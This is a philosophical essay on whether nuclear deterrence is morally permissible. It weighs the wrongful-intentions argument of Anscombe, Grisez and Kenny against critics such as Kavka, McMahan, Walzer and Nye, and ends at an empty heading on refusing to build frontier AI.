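Anscombe was not a pacifist. She complained that pacifists, by condemning all killing alike, had taught other people to ignore the difference between killing soldiers and killing children. She returned to this in "War and Murder", her contribution to *Nuclear Weapons: A Catholic Response*, Walter Stein's 1961 collection of Catholic arguments against taking part in the Western deterrent. She also attacked a common abuse of the doctrine of double effect, which says it can be permissible to cause a death one foresees but does not intend. A pilot who bombs a railway yard may foresee that people living beside it will die. But a pilot who burns down a district to break the enemy's morale cannot say he intends only the loss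 of morale, because the killing is how he means to bring it about.

In *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, a lecture from about 1982, the American moral theologian Grisez applied the same ban to his own country's weapons. He objected to American deterrence because he thought it included an intention to kill innocent people, by which he meant people not engaged in criminal or military violence, whatever their opinions or private morals. He did not object to deterrence or nuclear weapons as such. Unlike a pacifist, he thought a father may shoot a man who is trying to kidnap his child, and so may also threaten to shoot anyone who tries.

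Officials denied that they were threatening civilians "as such". Grisez pointed to a Joint Chiefs of Staff statement for 1983 that retaliation must be "focused on Soviet values". Strategists use "values" to mean people and property, as distinct from military forces. But he thought the choice of targets made no difference, because what the United States had chosen to threaten included the civilian deaths that even strikes on military bases would cause.

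Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, tests whether civilian deaths are a side effect or part of the plan by supposing that the adversary moves its civilians out of range. The planners should be relieved if the deaths were an unwanted side effect, but if the threat depended on them, the planners would have to find a way to put the civilians back in danger. Dworkin thinks a deterring state would have to do that.

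The test gives a different answer if an adversary mainly fears losing its army and its hold on power. A hostile review in Crisis Magazine of a later book by Grisez and two colleagues argued that Soviet leaders had never minded sacrificing their own citizens, so threatening those citizens did not restrain them. Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, has a good reply to the idea of a deterrent that spares cities. If the West made a limited strike, the Soviet Union would presumably refrain from destroying Western cities for fear of losing its own, so the deterrent would still depend on the threat to kill civilians. Even a limited strike would kill a huge number of people. American officials estimated that an attack on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and economic targets would quickly kill between 55 and 110 million people.

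### From killing to threatening

A defender of deterrence can agree with everything Anscombe wrote about Hiroshima and still say that a threat is meant to prevent another one. Opponents argue that threatening to bomb cities is also wrong by relying on the wrongful intentions principle, which holds that if an act is wrong, intending to do it, even conditionally, is wrong too. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Grisez defended the principle at length in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). Hanink's sympathetic review, *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, gives their wording as "one may not intend what one may not do".

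The principle's best-known critic, the American philosopher Gregory Kavka, admits that it seems obviously true. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he gives the example of a man whose plan to commit murder fails only because the victim has a heart attack first. We think this man is as bad as a murderer. If he had changed his mind on the way, we would say he had corrected a fault, so there was already a fault to correct. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez add that what people intend shapes who they are, so someone who has decided to kill an innocent person if necessary has already taken on the character of a murderer.

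Making an intention conditional can affect whether it is permissible. Kenny points out that a judge may intend to imprison a man if a court convicts him, but may not intend to imprison him regardless of the verdict. The condition matters here because imprisoning a convicted man is permissible. If an act is wrong in every circumstance, adding a condition cannot make it right to intend it. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez compare the deterrer to a bank robber who takes a hostage and means to kill her if the guards attack. The robber does not want to kill her. He expects the guards to hold back, and he makes the threat so that they will. Most people would still say he is prepared to commit murder.

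The principle supplies what the refusal argument still needed, a reason why being prepared to destroy a city is wrong even if nobody ever does it:

1. Retaliating would mean killing innocent people intentionally, which is wrong in all circumstances.
2. If it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to intend to do it should those circumstances arise.
3. So it is wrong to intend to retaliate if attacked.
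4. It is also wrong to require other people to be ready to retaliate, or to support a policy that requires it.
5. A deterrent does require it, so it is wrong to maintain one.

The rival's behaviour matters in this argument only as the circumstance in which one would retaliate, so nothing the rival does can lift the ban. Supporters could therefore accept the argument while being very pessimistic about the results of disarming. Grisez had no doubt that if the United States disarmed, the Soviet Union would reduce it to a puppet state and govern it brutally for years. He called this a frightful evil, and he rejected the slogan "better red than dead" in favour of "better anything than grave sin". He thought people should be ready to die to prevent Soviet rule, but should not commit mass murder, or be willing to, for the same purpose.

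Grisez also wrote that the alternative to Soviet rule in this world might be eternal punishment in the next. That will not persuade an atheist, but the argument does not need it. Kenny, an Oxford philosopher who had left the Catholic priesthood and become an agnostic, relied instead on Socrates' principle that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez also gave a secular example. Doctors have a duty to care for patients with kidney failure, but they may not take kidneys from healthy people without their consent, even if there is no other treatment. They argued that the West likewise had a duty to defend democracy but might have no permissible way of doing it.

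### If the threat is a bluff

A government could threaten to retaliate while secretly intending not to. It would be lying, but it would not intend to kill, and very few people would object to a lie that prevented a nuclear war. Grisez supposed, for the sake of argument, that President Reagan had privately decided never to give the order, and said that this would be to his credit.

Kenny also concedes that the leaders of a nuclear state need not positively intend to retaliate, as long as they have not ruled it out. An adversary mostly fears the weapons themselves and the chance that someone might be mad enough to fire them. McGeorge Bundy, once President Kennedy's national security adviser, called this "existential" deterrence. Kenny argues that even if this deterrence seems to need no wrongful intention, a nation has this power only if people in its armed forces are willing to use it. He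 thought the military profession an honourable one, and he found it horrible that a good serviceman now had to be willing to commit murder on a huge scale. He also thought that being willing to murder is wrong for the same reasons as intending to, so a leader who merely keeps the option open is still doing wrong.

In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) rejects the strict argument but agrees with Kenny that even a bluffing leader needs crews who would fire. He adds that no politician could run for office on a promise to bluff, so citizens who vote for a deterrent are authorising their leaders to mean the threat. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez similarly call deterrence a "social act", which takes the work of tens of thousands of people and the political support of many more.

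Dworkin objects that the crews intend to obey orders, as people in any army do, and not to retaliate. This fairly describes a recruit who promises to follow orders with little idea what they will be, but it is much less convincing for a missile crew, who spend their working lives preparing for one particular order and know what would happen if they carried it out.

McMahan also describes a case in which the strict argument seems to give the wrong answer. A head of state alone can release the weapons and is certain that she never will. If she bluffs that she would, she will almost certainly save millions of her citizens from a nuclear attack. Her officers don't know she is bluffing, and they intend to fire if she tells them to. The strict argument forbids the bluff because of the officers' intention, although there is no chance that anyone will act on it. McMahan thinks it would be her duty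 to bluff.

Here the strict argument looks too strict. Getting people to resolve to commit mass murder seems wrong even if one will never let them do it, but it is hard to believe that it is wrong enough to justify letting millions die to avoid it. Still, no nuclear state is like this one. British submarine commanders might have to act after the prime minister is dead, and a prime minister who is bluffing cannot guarantee that a successor will be bluffing too.

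### If forming the intention prevents the killing

Kavka's objection applies even when everyone making the threat intends to carry it out. He describes what he calls a Special Deterrent Situation in a paper first published in 1978, which became the opening chapter of his book. A nation is in this situation when four conditions hold. First, it probably cannot prevent a terrible and unjust attack unless it really intends to retaliate against innocent people. Second, that intention would very likely prevent the attack. Third, comparing the likely harms strongly favours having the intention. Fourth, it would be wrong to retaliate if the attack came anyway.

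To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that without the intention there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack that kills 50 million people. With it, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but an attack would lead to retaliation that kills another 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 25 million without the intention (0.5 × 50 million) and one million with it (0.01 × 100 million). Kavka concludes that it would be right to form the intention to do something wrong. If he is right, the wrongful intentions principle is false.

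An intention can have good effects that don't depend on anyone acting on it, though this is unusual. Kavka imagines someone who is offered a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make them ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, before the time for drinking, so the person has good reason to form the intention but no reason to carry it out. Kavka thinks this case refutes the philosopher David Gauthier, who had argued that if it is rational to adopt a threat, it is also rational to carry it out.

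Supporters of the principle have not always answered Kavka's case well. Kenny discusses a similar argument by the Jesuit Gerard Hughes and endorses the Catholic bishop Christopher Butler's reply that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise, and that if he isn't certain, he really does intend the wrong. Lackey (1986) calls this "much too cavalier" in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Kenny's book. Kavka claimed only that deterrence was likely enough to succeed to be worth the risk, not that it was certain to. Lackey also reports that most American philosophers who had written on deterrence sided with Kavka against the principle.

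A better reply starts from Kavka's own argument that a rational and morally good person could not form the intention to retaliate, because she would know that she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out when the time came. She would first have to corrupt herself, perhaps by re-educating herself until she cared more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka accepts this as a paradox. Someone who holds the strict view can say that this is what we would expect if the intention were wrong.

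Kavka's defense of such threats is also weaker than it first seems. James Sterba had compared the deterrer to a gunman who says "your money or your life". Kavka changes the story so that the victim had stolen the money from the gunman, who needs it for an emergency operation to save his child. He thinks the threat may then be permissible, and many readers will agree. But this gunman threatens only the thief, whereas nuclear deterrence also threatens innocent people. To match it, he would have to point the gun at the thief's small daughter and sincerely threaten to shoot her, which is much harder to accept.

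Someone could still accept it, though, if enough lives were at stake, and the disagreement is ultimately about what a moral constraint forbids. Kavka points out that a person can believe in an absolute ban on *doing* certain things and still accept a small risk of doing them later. Grisez thought the ban was on *choosing* them. He held that murder is wrong because of the will to destroy a human life, which is present as soon as someone resolves to kill. If Grisez is right, the resolution is wrong even if it prevents the killing. But in Kavka's example, the people who keep to this view probably let a great many others die. Whether those deaths count against the view is the subject of the charge that refusers care more about clean hands than about outcomes.

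### Doubts about the step from use to threat

McMahan opposes deterrence, and he thinks it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence requires governments to threaten. But he does not think deterrence is wrong because of the intention to retaliate. If the ban on that intention is not absolute, enough good can outweigh it, and a defender of deterrence will say that peace and freedom do. If the ban is absolute, McMahan argues, it has the absurd implication that keeping weapons that never have to be fired is just as wrong as destroying cities with them, because both break a ban that has no exceptions.

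Dworkin replies convincingly that two acts can both be forbidden without being equally bad. Firing at a baby with five bullets in the pistol would be slightly less bad than firing with six, but nobody may do either. Grisez reasoned in the same way about how a country that refused to disarm should arrange its weapons. He thought all the arrangements he discussed were murderous, but tentatively suggested that it would be less immoral to rely on submarines and aircraft and to aim openly at cities, because missiles that can destroy other missiles tempt both sides to strike first.

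In his other argument, McMahan imagines two countries that face the same nuclear-armed enemy. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have read the strict argument and have deliberately not decided what they would do, though they know they might well fire under pressure. The enemy senses their hesitation, so Incertia is more likely than Sinceria to be attacked, and therefore more likely to use its weapons. McMahan objects that the strict argument condemns Sinceria but not Incertia.

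Kenny would not excuse Incertia, because its leaders have kept mass killing as an option and its crews presumably have to be ready to fire. McMahan's example therefore counts only against a version of the argument that covers firm intentions but not willingness to kill. It does show that a scrupulous state of mind may not make the people at risk any safer, which is why McMahan would rather base the case against deterrence on the risk of killing than on the intention to kill.

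Dworkin agrees with Kenny and Grisez that using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them are both wrong, but he thinks they have the explanation backwards. Sometimes a fair warning makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong. He imagines a law that fines drunk drivers to pay the medical bills of people injured in road accidents. It would be unfair to take a driver's money for this without warning, since he may never have injured anyone. If the government announces the fine in advance, he can avoid it by driving sober, and he has no right to drive drunk anyway. Here the fine is permissible because threatening it was permissible. So the fact that an act is wrong when considered by itself does not always show that threatening it is wrong.

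Dworkin asks what a deterring state could say to the people it threatens. A Soviet child has done nothing wrong and can't prevent her government from attacking, so a warning gives her no way to avoid being killed. A Western government might tell her that deterrence makes her safer too, by preventing conventional wars. Dworkin doubts anyone knows whether this is true. He thinks that even if it were, only a community she belonged to and had some control over could rightly impose such a risk on her for her own good. He concludes that bombing civilians is wrong because threatening them is wrong.

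This damages the strict argument less than it might seem to. Dworkin shows that a policy can make some ordinary wrongs, such as taking a person's money, permissible. Anscombe and Grisez thought no policy could make it permissible to murder innocent people, and Dworkin's account of the Soviet child gives them no reason to change their minds. His explanation may even appeal more to someone who finds an absolute ban hard to believe, because it starts from what we owe the people we threaten. It is less clear that his explanation would hold "whatever others do". Dworkin thinks nobody can show that civilians on the other side gain from deterrence, and he has further objections in case somebody does, but he does not claim that his reasons would hold in the face of every possible catastrophe.

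### Who must stop, and how soon

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez hold that everyone with a part in the deterrent must do nothing that adopts, takes part in or supports it. According to Hanink, they apply this rule to elected officials, who should oppose bills that would maintain the weapons, to members of the armed forces, who should refuse orders to maintain them, and to technicians, who must not help to carry out the threat. Ordinary citizens should not support any national policy that presupposes the balance of power the deterrent provides, even if the policy is good in itself. Citizens may break the law in protest if they accept the legal penalty.

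In his earlier lecture Grisez told officers and officials to stop cooperating directly in the threat, and to resign if they had to. He was less strict with the people who make the weapons. He thought a worker could help build a missile without sharing the intention to use it, though he called such work morally questionable and wanted others to help the workers find different jobs. He cared most about whether a person shared the murderous intention, not simply whether the person's work was useful to those who did. What a welder in a submarine yard should do is therefore less definite on Grisez's view than under the plain five-step refusal argument.

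This also explains why the three authors allow citizens to pay their taxes and even to vote for candidates who support the deterrent. Grisez pointed out that most tax revenue funds good things, and that people who refuse to pay only shift the burden to others, often poorer than themselves. The three authors argued that a citizen who rejected every supporter of the deterrent would have nobody left to vote for. Hanink, who otherwise admires the book, finds this argument too easy. He suggests that it might show more respect for democracy to reject any candidate who would violate the ban on killing the innocent in the voter's name. Hanink seems to have the better argument. Someone who votes for a candidate because of her health policy need not intend her defence policy, but having nobody else to vote for is as much a reason to stay at home as to vote for her.

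Grisez wanted the United States to renounce and dismantle the deterrent "at once", and he and his two co-authors used the same words in 1987. He saw no point in giving up the intention while keeping the weapons, because a country's enemies could not be sure that it had really withdrawn its threat, and they might attack before it changed its mind. Anscombe's essays are about what counts as murder and do not set out a programme for disarmament.

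Kenny wrote that if a policy is murderous, it ought to be given up, "and that is an end of the matter". But his practical programme, as Lackey describes it, goes in stages. The West would cancel all its new nuclear systems, withdraw its short-range and intermediate-range missiles from Europe, scrap America's land-based missiles and bombers, and cut the British and French forces substantially. It would keep part of the submarine force, under a policy of possessing the weapons without using them.

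This is hard to reconcile with Kenny's own objection to deterrence. If the remaining crews still train to fire on command, they are still willing to commit murder. If they don't, his objection no longer applies, but by his own account it is not obvious that the weapons would deter anyone once a government had announced that it would never use them. Kenny did say that a country could keep the weapons only for some purpose other than the present deterrent policy. On that reading, he wants the country to end the murderous policy immediately and give up the weapons more gradually. That position is consistent, though Grisez would have thought it dangerous.

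The philosopher Barrie Paskins, who also condemned the intention, asked only for deep unilateral cuts. McMahan reports that Paskins compared the West to a man whose mistress might kill herself if he ended their affair abruptly. The affair is wrong, but ending it that way would also be wrong. The comparison works only if adultery is a wrong that may continue for a while to avoid something worse. Paskins would hardly have said that of a programme of actual killing, so McMahan suspects that he did not really think the threat was as bad as the act.

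### Catholic teaching on deterrence

Most of these writers were Catholics or had been, but the Catholic Church has never adopted their argument in full. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities, but neither approved nor condemned deterrence. The American bishops went further in a 1976 pastoral letter, which Grisez quotes, saying that it is wrong to attack civilian populations and "also wrong to threaten to attack them as part of a strategy of deterrence". That statement contains nearly all of his argument, and he complained that few bishops had concluded that the United States should disarm.

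Pope John Paul II, however, told the United Nations in a 1982 message that in the conditions of the time a deterrent balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards progressive disarmament, though not as an end in itself. The American bishops followed him in *The Challenge of Peace* in 1983. They wrote that nobody may intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence, but they gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" and said they did not advocate unilateral disarmament. According to Crisis Magazine, the chairman of the drafting committee, Archbishop Joseph Bernardin, had ruled out any support for unilateral nuclear disarmament before the discussions began.

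Kavka thinks the bishops accepted three claims that cannot all be true: that using the weapons would be wrong, that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, and that deterrence is permissible for now. They could avoid the contradiction if a deterrent could work without anyone being ready to kill civilians, but the evidence about crews makes that very hard to believe. Cardinal Basil Hume, who took much the same position in Britain, admitted it was strange. He thought servicemen deserved praise for helping to prevent war, but did not say what they should do if deterrence failed.

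Some bishops called deterrence a lesser evil that one could tolerate while working for disarmament. Grisez replied that people can tolerate others' wrongdoing when they have no right or power to stop it, but cannot tolerate their own, because they can stop. This is persuasive if deterrence is murderous, and it leaves the bishops with no good answer unless they give up one of their other claims. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez tried to reconcile their view with the Pope's by noting that he had never approved an intention to destroy cities. That is true of his wording, but the deterrents he was discussing in 1982 were the ones the three authors said depended on that intention.

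Papal teaching has since moved from the conditional acceptance of deterrence in 1982 to something much closer to their position. In November 2017 Pope Francis condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their possession, and at Hiroshima in 2019 he called possessing them immoral. In one respect this goes beyond Grisez, who did not think the weapons were immoral in themselves. Francis's successor, Pope Leo XIV, criticised nuclear deterrence in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026, saying that it rests on fear and force instead of law and trust. But the Holy See has worked for abolition mainly through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which it ratified in 2017, and in these statements neither pope told Catholics who serve on nuclear submarines to resign, as Grisez would have done.

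## The reply that refusal puts clean hands before outcomes

Germain Grisez expected that if the United States disarmed, the Soviet Union would govern it brutally for years, and he thought it should disarm anyway. The clean-hands objection is the charge that this kind of refusal protects the refuser's innocence at the cost of worse outcomes for others. People who make the charge often run three claims together:

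- Disarming would have worse results than keeping the weapons.
- A leader who answers for other people's lives may not put a private scruple before them.
- Even a real moral constraint gives way when enough lives are at stake.

A person can hold one of these claims without the others. Someone who thinks disarmament would make Britain safer rejects the claim about results, but may still want a prime minister who decides by results. A consequentialist doesn't need the claim about constraints giving way, because she doesn't believe in constraints. The claim about leaders doesn't obviously apply to people who aren't leaders, such as a welder.

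### Weber on the responsibility of politicians

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the objection its best-known form in a lecture to students, published in 1919, after Germany's defeat and during its revolution. In the translation in Generation Online's *Politics as Vocation*, he contrasts an "ethic of ultimate ends", which later writers usually call an ethic of conviction, with an "ethic of responsibility". Someone who follows the ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God, while someone who follows the ethic of responsibility has to answer for the results he could have foreseen. Weber's example is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist, who is unmoved by the argument that his action will strengthen reactionaries and make his own class worse off. If things go badly, the syndicalist will blame the world, other people's stupidity, or God's will. A responsible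 politician expects people to have ordinary failings and allows for them.

Weber thought this mattered especially in politics because politicians rely on violence. The Sermon on the Mount tells Christians not to resist evil by force, but Weber said a politician must do so, "or else you are responsible for the evil winning out". He respected anyone who lived by the gospel completely, as St Francis did, but thought such people should not try to save souls through politics. On this view, although a monk may choose not to defend himself, a defence minister has to defend other people.

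Weber's contrast does not fit Grisez very well. Grisez described the foreseeable results of disarmament in frightening detail, and he didn't excuse them by blaming the world's stupidity. He took them into account and still thought there was one thing his country must not do to prevent them. Most people combine the two ethics in this way. The finance director of a failing company is responsible for its workers' jobs, but few would call her irresponsible for refusing to falsify the accounts to save those jobs.

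Weber himself left room for refusal on principle. He said that no system of ethics can settle when a good end justifies dangerous means. He suspected that nine out of ten people who talked about their convictions were windbags, but he was moved by a mature person who feels responsible for consequences and at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He called the ethics of conviction and responsibility "supplements" to each other. He also said that the results of political action regularly have little to do with what people intended. This is awkward for his own view, because an ethic of foreseeable results gives little guidance to politicians who can't foresee much.

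### Niebuhr on making other people pay

The American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, a former pacifist, was concerned more with the people a refusal harms than with the refuser's state of mind. From 1940, as Providence (2020) recounts, he argued that keeping fastidiously out of world affairs could let worse injustices triumph. In a 1941 article, available as Religion Online's *Christian Faith and the World Crisis*, he argued that pacifists confused an individual's act of self-denial with "a political policy of submission to injustice", which sacrifices other people's lives and interests. He thought medieval perfectionists had avoided this mistake, since a monk had no wife or children to suffer for his absolute ethic. A nation that gives up its defences puts at risk children, citizens who voted against the policy, and perhaps allies who were relying on it.

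Anthony Kenny based his case on the principle that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it, but a government that acts on that principle decides for its citizens that they will suffer the wrong. This objection is harder for refusers to answer than anything in Weber. Deterrence has the same fault, however, because it makes the people of Moscow hostages for the safety of London without their agreement.

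After the war Niebuhr turned the criticism on Americans who were uneasy about their country's new power. In a passage reprinted in Harper's, *Niebuhr on the Ethical Use of Power* (2007), he complained of idealists who wanted their country to give up its power, and the duties that came with it, to protect "the purity of our soul". He was just as critical of idealists who covered up every moral ambiguity in what their country did. According to Colm McKeogh, Niebuhr saw guilt even in a reluctant use of the minimum force needed to stop an aggressor. If Niebuhr was right, nobody can have clean hands, including those who refuse.

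Elizabeth Anscombe would have thought this dangerous, because people who believe that killing an enemy soldier already makes them guilty may see bombing a city as no different in kind. Niebuhr's criticism of people who renounce force altogether doesn't apply to her or to Grisez. But Niebuhr's point about other people's lives still applies to them if a country without nuclear weapons could not defend itself against one that had them.

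### Bevan on influence

Aneurin Bevan, Labour's spokesman on foreign affairs, argued from likely results when he opposed what The Spectator (1957) called the Norwood resolution, which urged Britain to give up the hydrogen bomb unilaterally. He told delegates at the party's Brighton conference in October 1957 that he was as strongly against the bomb as ever, and that they disagreed only about "the most effective way of getting the damn thing destroyed". Time's *Ready for Power* reports his argument that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would poison Britain too, so he wanted a chance to influence both of them. He thought disarming alone would demolish Britain's relations with other countries and put nothing in their place. This was what he meant by sending a foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber", and he dismissed the resolution as "an emotional spasm".

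Delegates shouted in protest. Frank Cousins, the leader of the transport workers' union, had spoken against the bomb for the sake of his six-year-old daughter, but his delegation voted 16 to 14 to back Bevan. The conference overwhelmingly rejected the resolution.

Bevan thought the bomb gave British diplomats influence, and his case did not depend on Britain needing it to deter a Soviet attack. The Conservatives also thought it gave Britain influence. Harold Macmillan, the Conservative prime minister, once said that the bomb "makes the U.S. pay greater regard to our point of view", according to a later Time report on Labour's nuclear troubles. Priestley (1957), in *Britain and the nuclear bombs*, thought Bevan had begun to sound like a "Foreign Office spokesman". Russell replied that Bevan and the government were basing their decision on Britain's rank as a Great Power when they should have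 based it on human survival, and that they had ignored how soon many other states would have the bomb.

Later events support Bevan only a little. Britain did help negotiate the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But nearly seventy years after his speech, none of the three states that had the bomb in 1957 has given it up, and six more have acquired it and kept it. Nobody can know whether Britain would have achieved more without the bomb. Bevan's argument also would not move someone who thinks it wrong to prepare to bomb cities, whether to gain influence or to win a war.

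### Walzer on dirty hands

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, takes the refuser's scruples much more seriously. In *Political Action* (1973), he argues that a politician can do exactly the right thing, judged by its results, and still be guilty of a moral wrong. He calls this having dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently.

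Walzer imagines a politician who has won office on a promise to end a colonial war. His side has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within 24 hours. The politician orders the man tortured, even though he believes torture is always wrong. Walzer thinks we would want him to give the order, but that he commits a moral crime by doing so. He should therefore believe that he is guilty, not just feel sad, and perhaps do penance.

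If the politician refused, he would keep his innocence but might "fail to measure up to the duties of his office". He chose to seek power, and other people are relying on how he uses it. Walzer says politicians may well have no right to keep their hands clean, but the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. So even if Walzer is right about prime ministers, he gives a welder no reason to stay at the submarine yard. A naval officer who resigns before a crisis is also exercising the right Walzer describes.

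"Private scruple" is also a poor description of a refusal that voters have chosen. If a party won an election on a promise to scrap Trident, its leader would be failing in her duty if she kept Trident. Niebuhr's objection would still apply, though, because the people who voted against her, and their children, would have to live with the danger too.

### Supreme emergency and thresholds

Walzer's torturer breaks a rule to save the residents of some apartment buildings. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) allows nations to do something similar in what he calls a supreme emergency. As Lund (2011) summarises the rule in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, a nation fighting a just war may attack enemy civilians indiscriminately if that is necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. The usual example is the British bombing of German cities in the early 1940s, when a Nazi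 victory seemed possible and Britain had few other ways to fight back. Walzer did not extend the exemption to Hiroshima, so he and Anscombe agreed that Truman had done wrong.

This is a threshold view of the ban on killing civilians, on which a modest gain in lives cannot justify overriding the ban, but preventing a large enough disaster can. Walzer reluctantly accepted nuclear deterrence for a similar reason. He wrote, "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it" (quoted in Hendrickson, *In Defense of Realism*), and he thought nuclear war would be so terrible that the threat seemed defensible by comparison.

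Walzer's exemption for wartime bombing is doubtful when extended to deterrence. It requires imminent defeat, which Britain does not face in an ordinary year with one submarine on patrol. Walzer answered that nuclear weapons have made the emergency permanent, but a ban with a permanent exception gives very little protection to the people it was meant to protect.

It is also unclear who may claim the exception. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether a nation's enemies could claim it too. If they can, Russia and North Korea would be permitted to threaten cities whenever they face a defeat that would be disastrous for them. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass includes supreme emergency among the justifications for acquiring nuclear weapons since 1945, and finds most of those justifications badly flawed.

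Still, it is hard to believe that no number of lives could be enough. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, asks whether someone who had captured a nuclear terrorist about to destroy a city would follow the rules or torture him for the code that would stop the attack. Many people who think torture is wrong would hesitate. But the terrorist is responsible for the danger and could be forced to end it. Neither is true of the residents of an enemy city, so a person could accept torture in Nye's case and still refuse to threaten those residents.

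### Nye, Quinlan and Sagan in defence of deterrence

Nye ran American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons under President Carter, and wondered at the time whether his work was morally justified. He worked out his answer in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). *Reviving Nuclear Ethics* (Doyle, 2010) lists Nye's five maxims: self-defence is a just but limited cause; never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons; minimise harm to innocent people; reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term; and rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

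Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, defends the same maxims nearly forty years later. He is a cautious consequentialist who counts the long-term damage done by breaking good rules among an act's consequences. He would not send an innocent man to prison to deter thieves. But he is unconvinced by the absolutist who would do right "though the world should perish", now that the world might perish. He writes that trade-offs leave people feeling that their hands are dirty, but that this is better than "a purity that leads to having no hands at all".

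Nye thinks unilateral disarmament could embolden aggressors and leave a country "both red and dead", conquered and bombed as well. He also answers the argument, made earlier by Russell, that deterrence must eventually fail. He says a risk of 1 per cent every forty years would add up to a 99 per cent chance of war over eight thousand years (the correct figure is about 87 per cent), but only if what happens in one period has no effect on the next. Nuclear risks do depend on earlier events. War was less likely in 1963, for example, because the Cuban missile crisis had terrified both governments the year before. This is a good reply about wars that leaders choose, but it is weaker for accidents, which Nye admits might behave more like coin flips.

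Michael Quinlan, a Catholic who became the most senior civil servant at the British Ministry of Defence, defended deterrence on different grounds. He did not rely on bluff, because he agreed with Grisez and Kenny that nuclear weapons deter only if someone might really use them. But he thought that some uses, against military targets, could satisfy the Catholic rules for a just war, so he avoided the contradiction that troubled the American bishops. He argued that a government can protect its people without intending murder, not that good results excuse murder. This argument fails if the strikes that deter an enemy would have to include killing city populations.

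Quinlan and Nye both inspired *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (Roberts 2023), a collection of essays by people who have worked on nuclear policy. Roberts writes that many supporters of deterrence consider it a moral obligation because governments have a duty to protect their people. One contributor, Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, thinks deterrence worked in the Cold War but says that this does not make it moral. He objects that it holds an entire population hostage and that governments also owe something to people outside their borders. He concludes that deterrence can be moral only as part of a policy that aims at security for everyone, including the enemy.

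In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Scott Sagan opposes unilateral American disarmament but says that nuclear states should threaten an enemy's armed forces and leaders and never target civilians, even in reply to an attack on their own. He thinks this would also deter better, because dictators may care more about their armies and their own lives than about their citizens, and because an enemy may think a threat to massacre civilians is a bluff. He would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and only where conventional weapons could not do the job. When a critic told him privately that reducing accidental civilian deaths would weaken deterrence, Sagan answered that if the United States relies on those deaths to deter, they are not accidental.

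If Sagan's plan worked, people could have most of the benefits of deterrence without intending to kill civilians, and the two sides would have much less to argue about. But Nye points out that some military targets are so close to cities that the distinction between soldiers and civilians hardly matters. An enemy's leaders also tend to live in its capital. Sagan himself compares relying on deterrence to walking across thin ice, which may give way however long it has held.

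### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that if a country keeps its nuclear weapons, there is a 1 per cent chance of a war in which it kills 50 million people. If it disarms, there is a 3 per cent chance that its rival attacks and kills 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 500,000 if it keeps the weapons (0.01 × 50 million) and 1.5 million if it disarms (0.03 × 50 million).

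A consequentialist would keep the weapons because on average that saves a million lives, and it doesn't matter to her which side does the killing. Doyle mentions the common objection that we would never tie babies to the front bumpers of cars to prevent accidents. The consequentialist can reply that the terror to parents and babies would outweigh the benefit, but if it did not, she would have to support the practice.

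An absolutist would disarm, because keeping the weapons means being prepared to kill 50 million people, and he thinks nobody may do that for any purpose. He can regret the extra million expected deaths and still hold that the rival who did the killing would be the murderer.

Someone who believes in thresholds must decide where hers is before she can answer. If she thinks the ban stops applying when breaking it would save 100,000 lives, she will keep the weapons. If she thinks it stops applying only when obeying it would cause at least ten times as many expected deaths as breaking it, she will disarm, because here obeying it would cause only three times as many. She will probably also disarm if she adopts Walzer's wartime requirement that the disaster be imminent, since there is only a 3 per cent chance that the rival will ever attack.

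If the probabilities are reversed, so that keeping the weapons carries the 3 per cent risk and disarming the 1 per cent risk, the consequentialist changes her mind and disarms. The absolutist disarms for the same reason as before. The believer in thresholds disarms whatever her threshold, because breaking the ban no longer saves anyone. All three recommend the same policy, but the consequentialist would want the weapons back if the estimates changed again.

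A leader's duty to her own people can conflict with minimizing deaths. In this example, foreigners die if the country keeps its weapons, and mostly its own citizens die if it disarms. With the probabilities reversed, a prime minister who gave each citizen's life more than three times the weight of a foreigner's would still keep the weapons, although three times as many people would be likely to die. She might be right about what she owes her voters, but she could not then accuse refusers of caring too little about how many people die.

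The consequentialist's answer also depends heavily on the estimates. If a war would kill 50 million on each side, keeping the weapons would lead to a million expected deaths, and it would no longer be the better choice if the chance of war rose above 1.5 per cent. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Nye notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the 1962 crisis at between one in three and one in two, and historians still can't say whether he was close. The philosopher Douglas Lackey estimated that disarming would lead to fewer deaths than keeping the weapons.

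## The case for refusing to build frontier AI

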